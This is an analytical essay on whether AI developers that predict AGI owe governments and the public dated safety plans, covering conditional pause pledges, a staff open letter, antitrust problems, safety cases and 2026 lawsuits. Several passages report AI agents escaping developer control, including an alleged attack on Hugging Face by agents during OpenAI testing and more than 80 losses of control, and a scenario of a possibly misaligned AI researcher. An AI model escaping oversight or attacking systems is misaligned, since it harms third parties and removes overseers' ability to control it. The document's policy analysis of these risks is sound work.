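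Amodei's essay contains another good reason for companies to keep planning, though he used it to explain his caution about early legislation. Anthropic had found that when it set its safety requirements in advance, minor ones could take up 95% of its compliance work, while serious risks might be missing from the list. A company can correct its own policy much faster than Congress can correct a law, so companies can try out deadlines and safeguards first, and legislators can copy the ones that work.

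### The workers' appeal

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and counted 1,224 signatures. The signers included Amodei, Pachocki and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement.

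The statement's signatories asked only that the US government support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause but wanted to be able to have one (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

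Signatories made up only 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind, according to an early count that Mowshowitz quoted, which took staff numbers from LinkedIn. That is still a lot of people to agree in public that their own industry might need slowing down, especially since many of them were senior.

Dean Ball of OpenAI, one of the signatories, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but wrote that failing to plan how to carry one out "would be negligent". He thought the United States and China could begin without waiting for a global agreement.

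Nate Soares of MIRI thought the statement was decent by the standards of 2024 but too soft. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would be satisfied with a joint statement about how much it could improve people's commutes. Mowshowitz thought some of Soares's criticism was too harsh, and that fewer people would have signed a more strongly worded statement.

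Mowshowitz is probably right about the signatures. But the statement calls only on the government to act, although several signatories help run the companies. Amodei could have promised to publish Anthropic's conditions for joining a slowdown the same day, without waiting for the government to build anything. Anthropic had at least promised in June to research how companies could verify each other's pauses.

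### From an unconditional pause to a conditional one

The companies' safety frameworks had meanwhile moved in the same direction. When Anthropic introduced its policy in 2023, it wrote that its safety levels implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind, according to PC Gamer. The May 2025 version still committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm "unless we have implemented safety and security measures" that kept the risk acceptable. Neither passage made an exception based on what other companies were doing.

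In February 2026 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* added an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". The Future of Life Institute's reviewers described the change as a retreat, because Anthropic had earlier committed to pause alone and now promised to consider pausing, depending on competitors. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic wrote that if the means of verification existed, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

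An Anthropic executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while "competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. This argument has some merit. If Anthropic's leaders had privately concluded that they would never stop alone, changing the policy was more honest than leaving in place a promise they expected to break.

But Anthropic's earlier promise to stop mattered only because its rivals might not. A company hardly needs a policy to make it stop once every other company has stopped. Anthropic already had rivals in 2023, so it could have made the promise conditional from the start.

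The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found the same tendency at other companies. They reported that OpenAI's updated framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors, and that Google DeepMind had in effect dropped the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. They called this a "moving goalpost", a criticism that Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The phrase is fair in Anthropic's case, because the company relaxed the rule two weeks after reporting that it was getting harder to show that its models were below the research threshold.

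The reviewers worried most about every company adopting a conditional promise. Suppose three companies each promise to pause if the other two do. All three can keep racing forever without breaking a promise, because none has to go first. For them to stop, one has to make an offer the others can accept, such as "we will stop on 1 March if both of you sign by 1 February and let inspectors in".

### The missing trigger and judge

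None of the companies has made an offer like that. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that the companies' calls for a joint pause don't define what would start it, what would end it, or who would decide. Anthropic itself had written that a credible pause needs all of these.

They are hard to define, but Anthropic has already done some of the work. Its safety policy includes a measurable threshold, which is a doubling of the pace of AI progress. METR has used the company's unpublished figures to check how close it was to that threshold. Anthropic could propose the threshold as the trigger and an organisation like METR as the judge. Companies would still argue about borderline cases, but they would be using the same threshold.

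In September 2026, the legislators who sponsored three of the strongest state AI laws asked for something similar. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on the companies to negotiate a pacing agreement immediately and let third parties verify it. The legislators did not see this as a substitute for government action, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond.

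The companies' lobbying makes their appeals to government harder to take at face value. The institute's reviewers noted that OpenAI had opposed California's AI safety law, SB 53, and later praised laws like it as a model for Congress. They found Google DeepMind "largely uncooperative on policy", despite Hassabis's public statements. OpenAI's June proposal would also have Congress override state laws on the same risks. A single national standard is a reasonable goal, but a company that fights state audits before that standard exists helps prevent any audits from taking place.

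The criticism applies much less to Anthropic, which supported SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. The reviewers judged its policy work generally positive. But even a company that sincerely supports regulation has to decide what to do until that regulation is in place.

Hobbhahn's sketch was a plan for exactly that period, since he assumed that coordination would fail. A company could write its own version in a few sentences:

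> If no agreement is in force when our AI can replace our researchers, we will wait up to three months for our monitoring to pass an outside test. If it still fails, we will go ahead anyway and publish our estimate of the risk.

Many people would find this alarming, and some would demand that the company promise to stop for longer, but they would know what to demand. A government trying to arrange a joint slowdown would also find it useful to know how long each company would wait without one.

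### China and the antitrust suit

The companies also face obstacles they can't remove themselves. On 8 September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead in AI, Axios reported. David Sacks had argued against a new AI regulator, saying China would not accept the same constraints, according to Fortune (2026).

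Bessent's position overlaps with that of the companies, which also say they can't stop alone. They disagree about whether to look for a way to stop together. Bessent treated China's refusal as settled, while Ball wanted the United States to work on an agreement with China. Bessent didn't oppose all oversight. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy cite a Bloomberg report that the White House was reviewing a proposal he had helped develop for a FINRA-style AI body.

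Verification would be difficult even if both governments wanted a deal. Anthropic wrote that companies can hide a training run far more easily than a country can hide a missile silo, and that whoever secretly continued could take the lead. Countries have verified arms treaties, but they took decades to build the methods and the trust.

Amodei wants democracies to form a coalition that denies advanced chips to adversaries, including China. This complicates Anthropic's call for a pause, which would need developers in several countries to stop together. Denying China chips could give American companies a longer lead, and so more time to slow down safely, but it could also make China less willing to trust an American proposal to stop. Some Chinese observers were already suspicious, and Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) drew attention to how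 soon Anthropic's call had followed its confidential stock market filing.

American antitrust law is another obstacle. It restricts agreements between competitors to hold back what they sell, and a joint slowdown could look like one. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI researcher who signed the workers' statement, mentioned antitrust among the difficulties. In its June proposal, OpenAI asked for legal certainty so that companies could share safety methods and lessons from incidents, but it did not list an agreed slowdown among the activities it wanted protected.

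In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down AI amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

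The suit gives companies good reason to be careful about negotiating a joint pause without the government's help. But it hardly justifies failing to publish their own plans, because antitrust law generally lets a company decide by itself when to release a product. A company that says "we will stop if our monitoring fails" is describing its own conduct, whereas "we will stop if our competitors do" sounds much more like a proposal for an agreement. The companies may have made this legal problem slightly worse by making their promises conditional on what rivals do.

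### What the reply concedes

Executives who give this reply accept most of the original argument. They can't ask governments to prepare within months while maintaining that AGI is too uncertain to prepare for, or that their forecasts were only advertising. They also can't easily claim to have an adequate unpublished plan. Amodei and Pachocki signed a statement that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of AI. Hassabis wrote that people could deal with the technical risks "only if we give ourselves the time and space", which he said they were not currently doing.

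The remaining dispute is over how much of the work belongs to the companies. Governments would have to verify a slowdown, deal with China and protect the companies from antitrust suits. But no government can work out when Anthropic's monitoring will be ready, which OpenAI employee can switch off a model, or how much of its lead Google DeepMind would give up to finish a safeguard. The companies would have to answer those questions even under a treaty, and they can start before one is signed.

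## Whether a public prediction creates a duty

The four replies dispute the forecasts, the plans and who should make the plans. None disputes that a company has a duty to prepare for a danger it expects to create, and critics rarely argue for this duty because it seems obvious. The reason for the duty determines whether a company that makes no forecasts also has it, and whether anyone else is entitled to see the preparations.

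### Risk without consent

Most people whom AGI could harm have never agreed to the risk, and nearly all of them have no say in the decisions of the companies building it. A mountaineer may accept a 1% chance of dying on a climb, but may not roll a boulder that has a 1% chance of killing someone in the valley. If a company thought its model had a 1% chance of killing everyone, it would be imposing 80 million expected deaths on a world of 8 billion people.

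If every risk needed the consent of everyone exposed to it, nobody could drive a car. In 2003 the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed that exposing people to a risk is acceptable if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Driving roughly passes this test. Pedestrians benefit from ambulances and deliveries, while speed limits and driving tests keep the danger down. AGI might offer enough benefit to pass too if it cured diseases for everyone, as Amodei hopes. But someone also has to keep the risk within fair limits, as governments rather than drivers do for driving.

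This is the strongest ground for a duty to prepare, and it applies whether or not the company has said anything in public. A company could meet the duty without a plan by not building the system, but one that goes ahead needs safeguards in place before the danger arrives.

### Saying one thing and doing another

Hypocrisy is a weaker ground for criticism than it looks. Critics often frame their complaint this way, saying that a company predicts AGI in two years but behaves as if it were twenty years away. But a company that announced that it expected AGI in two years, thought AGI might kill everyone and had no intention of preparing would be acting consistently with its words, and it would be much worse than a hypocrite.

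A company that has asked other people to act on its forecast has a greater duty to explain any inconsistency between that forecast and its own safety plan. Anthropic used its early dates to support its advice to the White House, which included tighter export controls and far more electricity for AI. On this ground, Anthropic owes more of an explanation than Google DeepMind, whose paper only described its date as plausible.

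### The practice in nuclear power and aviation

In some industries, an operator has to show that a system is safe before switching it on. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Engineers in this tradition begin a safety case when they start designing a system and keep revising it until they retire the system. They identify what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how harmful it would be, decide how much risk is acceptable, and record how they have reduced it.

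Feakins and colleagues think AI developers have borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. Developers tend to write AI safety cases after training, and argue that a model is safe to release because testers found nothing seriously wrong with it. Aircraft makers also run tests, such as for bird strikes, but an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development. A safety case in this older sense is much closer to the plan that critics want, because developers have to start writing it before the system exists.

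Nuclear operators owe people this care because a reactor can poison a region whose residents haven't agreed to the risk. An industry's practice alone doesn't create a moral duty, but this one shows that the demand is ordinary and that the operator, rather than the neighbours, bears the burden of proof on safety.

An early safety case for AI can't be as detailed as one for a reactor, because a developer knows less about what it is building, but some important decisions come early. For instance, a developer can change its training methods to limit what a model knows about weapons. Before building a new design whose reasoning people can't read, it can also consider the danger.

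### What a warning proves in court

Courts judge negligence by whether a careful person in the defendant's position would have foreseen the harm and done more to prevent it. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose and sank, the American judge Learned Hand expressed this test as a formula. A defendant is negligent for omitting a precaution if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss.

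Suppose a monitoring system costs $1 billion and would reduce the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one percentage point. It would prevent an expected loss of $10 billion, ten times its cost, so a company that left it out would be negligent under the formula. Courts don't apply the formula this mechanically, and any figures for AGI are guesses. But an executive who publicly estimates the danger gives the other side in a lawsuit a figure to use for P, the probability of harm.

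A court judges whether harm was foreseeable by asking what a careful developer would have foreseen, so foreseeability doesn't depend on the company's warning. The warning does make the company's knowledge much easier to prove, though that knowledge can sometimes be proved without one. Ford had not warned the public about the Pinto's fuel tank, but a California jury that heard about the company's own crash tests awarded $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge reduced this to $3.5 million, and an appeals court upheld the lower figure in 1981.

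Negligence law mainly compensates people after they have been hurt. The prospect of paying damages may persuade a company to prepare for ordinary accidents, but damages can't compensate anyone for human extinction, and a company can't lose more money than it has.

### The company that says nothing

A company's duty to prepare for AGI can't come from its public forecast. Three companies could be training much the same model, where one publicly expects AGI by 2028, another expects the same but tells nobody, and the third has never thought about it. Their models are equally dangerous to everyone else. But if the forecast created the duty, only the first company would have to prepare, and the easiest way for it to avoid the duty would be to stop making forecasts in public.

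The duty must therefore come from the risk that a careful company would see, since nobody knows the true risk. Ignorance doesn't excuse a company that never looked, just as it doesn't excuse a haulier who never checks the brakes. The mismatch argument's premise about preparing covers only dangers that a company believes in, but it should also cover those the company ought to have noticed. A public forecast is evidence of what the company knew, and it gives outsiders a deadline to hold the company to.

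In principle, then, silent companies owe as much as those that make public predictions, but critics can quote only the people who speak. An executive who discusses extinction provides quotations for lawsuits and campaigns, and company lawyers will notice this. If executives respond by keeping quiet, governments will lose forecasts from some of the people who know most about unreleased models.

This is a serious objection to how critics apply the duty, though not to the duty itself, and courts and legislators have dealt with similar problems. If a shop mends its stairs after a customer falls, American courts generally don't let the customer use the repair to prove negligence, partly because shops might otherwise leave their stairs broken. In 1995 Congress gave listed companies some protection from private suits over forecasts that carry proper warnings, but it excluded forecasts made in initial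 public offerings such as Anthropic's. Legislators could protect honest AI forecasts similarly. They could also require every developer to make a forecast, so that no company would gain by staying silent.

### Who is entitled to see the preparations

A company can have a duty to prepare for AGI without having a duty to publish its safety plans. Nuclear operators and aircraft makers show their safety evidence to a regulator, and the public usually sees much less of it. An inspector who can stop the work protects people better than a published plan that nobody has to act on.

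This arrangement needs an inspector, however, and in December 2026 no American agency had general authority to stop a company from training or using a dangerous model. Publication was therefore one of the few ways for outsiders to check a company's preparations. A strong regulator would weaken the case for publishing technical details, which companies often have good reason to keep confidential. There would still be a case for publishing how much risk a company accepts, because that is a judgement about other people's lives, and those people can't object to a limit they haven't seen.

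The speed of events is another reason to publish early. In 2025, AI Futures, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, imagined a company with only weeks to decide whether to hand its computers to a superhuman AI researcher that might be misaligned. Nobody would have time to consult Congress or the public. The group also expected companies to write fairer rules now, before they know which rules will favour them. For example, a company that has just gained a three-month lead will easily find reasons to reject a three-month pause as too long.

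AI Futures mostly wanted companies to be open with governments, which would have to impose rules on the companies' rivals and negotiate with China. It thought officials could not respond competently if they learned about a superhuman AI researcher from a midnight phone call. This supports telling officials everything, and telling the public enough to influence the decision while there is still time.

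### What companies promised and what the rules require

By December 2026 governments had turned parts of this duty into promises, guidance and law.

| Commitment or law | What companies publish | What only governments see | Tied to the company's own forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | A safety framework with risk thresholds | More detail, shared with trusted bodies such as a home government | No |
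| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where necessary to assess or reduce risk | Full framework, model reports and serious incident reports | Yes, by estimated dates for reaching higher risk tiers |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A safety framework, and a report on each new model | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | No |
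| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | A safety framework, and a report on each new model | Incident reports | No |

At a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit of February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. They made no exception for competitors' actions, so the conditional pauses of 2026 are hard to reconcile with this promise. But the commitments were voluntary, and no court or regulator can enforce them.

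The EU's code comes much closer to what critics want. It gives developers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. AI Futures reported that all the leading American AGI companies except Meta had said they would follow the code. A company that signs must write a safety framework and give it to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models.

Under the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company divides its main risks into tiers and describes the safeguards it would need at each one. It also estimates when it will have a model above the highest tier its models have already reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, but the company must justify it and explain its assumptions. The company's framework must also assign responsibility for managing the risks.

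That is most of a safety plan, but the code doesn't require the company to estimate how long each safeguard will take to build. A company could therefore tell the AI Office that it will need much better security in 2028 without showing that the security will be ready by then.

The code also deals with much of the candour problem. Every company that signs has to make forecasts, EU confidentiality rules protect those forecasts, and the code accepts that information about future developments may change. If a company told the AI Office to expect a dangerous tier in 2031 and its chief executive told investors to expect AGI in 2027, an official could ask why the dates differ. The public usually couldn't, because the company has to publish only what is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The dates might differ because the tiers measure particular dangers, such as loss of control, and a company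 might reach one well before or after AGI.

The code is weakest for AI that a company does not release. A company has to send its model report before putting a model on the market, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains, so it may not produce one for a model it never sells. The European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of revenue. AI Futures expected the threat of fines to matter less as companies approached AGI and found it more valuable to use their best models for research than to sell them in Europe. It still thought the compliance work would be useful, since a company would have no reason to throw away its risk assessments or dismiss the safety staff it had hired.

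California law covers internal use more directly. It requires large developers to publish a framework on their websites and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that companies may redact the framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security.

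They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the danger is imminent, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. The public gets only an annual, anonymised account of these incidents, which the law firm Fisher Phillips says the state must start publishing by January 2027.

SB 53 doesn't require a company's safety framework to be adequate. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) noted that the law "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose. The law mainly punishes companies for making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or failing to follow their own frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

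In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking this law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed the accusation. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that a violation would be especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. He said a company must "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", be honest about it and follow it.

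A company that put firm deadlines in its framework could be fined for missing them, while one that published vague principles would have little to violate, so the candour problem arises here too. The ban on misleading statements helps only a little, because it stops companies from playing down a catastrophic risk but doesn't require them to make predictions. A legislator who wanted dated plans would have to require dates from every company and let companies revise them honestly without penalty.

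The original version of New York's RAISE Act would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have given companies a duty to make their models safe, not just to describe how they manage risks. The final version dropped the ban and followed California's SB 53 more closely, though it gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident and creates a state office to oversee them. Neither state requires a company to say when it expects AGI.

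### The suit to halt frontier development

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits (Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a San Francisco court. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the companies have "no realistic plan to prevent the continued harm caused by their technology". It cites the companies' own warnings as evidence, including Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes really badly and Google DeepMind's view that AGI is plausible by 2030.

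The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that they call unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement
- developing AGI or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
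- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the health or property of the community at large.

Private plaintiffs can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property because of the practice. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a medical association in 2023, so this part of the case has some legal support.

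The order the nonprofits want is much harder to justify. According to *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), it would stop the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best systems on the day of the suit, and would prohibit AI from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable AI. This goes well beyond the mismatch argument, since even a company with an excellent published safety plan would have to stop.

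Hetzscholdt found the evidence of control problems persuasive, but pointed out that proving a serious risk doesn't prove that a court may halt a whole kind of technology. Engineers can't predict everything about aircraft or medicines either, but governments allow both because people can limit and monitor the risks. Other lawyers had doubts before the suit began. In September, Law360 published an article headlined "Sue To Stop AI Armageddon? Not So Fast, Attys Say".

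Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reported that Meta declined to comment on the suit and the other companies did not immediately respond. According to Bot Mutiny, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled as of 13 November. There appears to have been no ruling by early December.

The complaint gives some support to the worry about candour, because it quotes most heavily from the executives who have spoken most openly. It even quotes Altman's remark in 2015, before OpenAI existed, that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", which proves little about what the company knows now. But Meta was sued too, even though its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had said less. The complaint quotes him mentioning only "many important concerns" about safety and control.

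### Warnings about harm that has already happened

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought a more conventional case against OpenAI alone on 16 November. It relies on the same Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, but it concerns July's attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

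Bonta doesn't have to persuade a judge that AGI is coming, because the attack has a known victim and cause. His complaint alleges that OpenAI warned about AI cyberattacks for nearly a decade while misleadingly assuring the public that it had strong safeguards. If that is true, OpenAI's mistake was the false assurances, not the warnings. A careful lawyer might therefore advise a company to keep issuing warnings but check that what it says about its safeguards is accurate.

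Florida sued OpenAI in June, mainly over harm to ChatGPT's users. Two of the suit's ten counts are for negligence, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. In September the state also asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, a request that was still pending in mid-November. After that filing, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable models until it had additional safeguards, Claims Journal reported.

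Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, and their request comes closest to turning the duty to prepare into a court order. They want to bar the company from developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. According to Pachocki, OpenAI can't yet ensure this, so granting the request could force the company to suspend its March 2028 target until it can.
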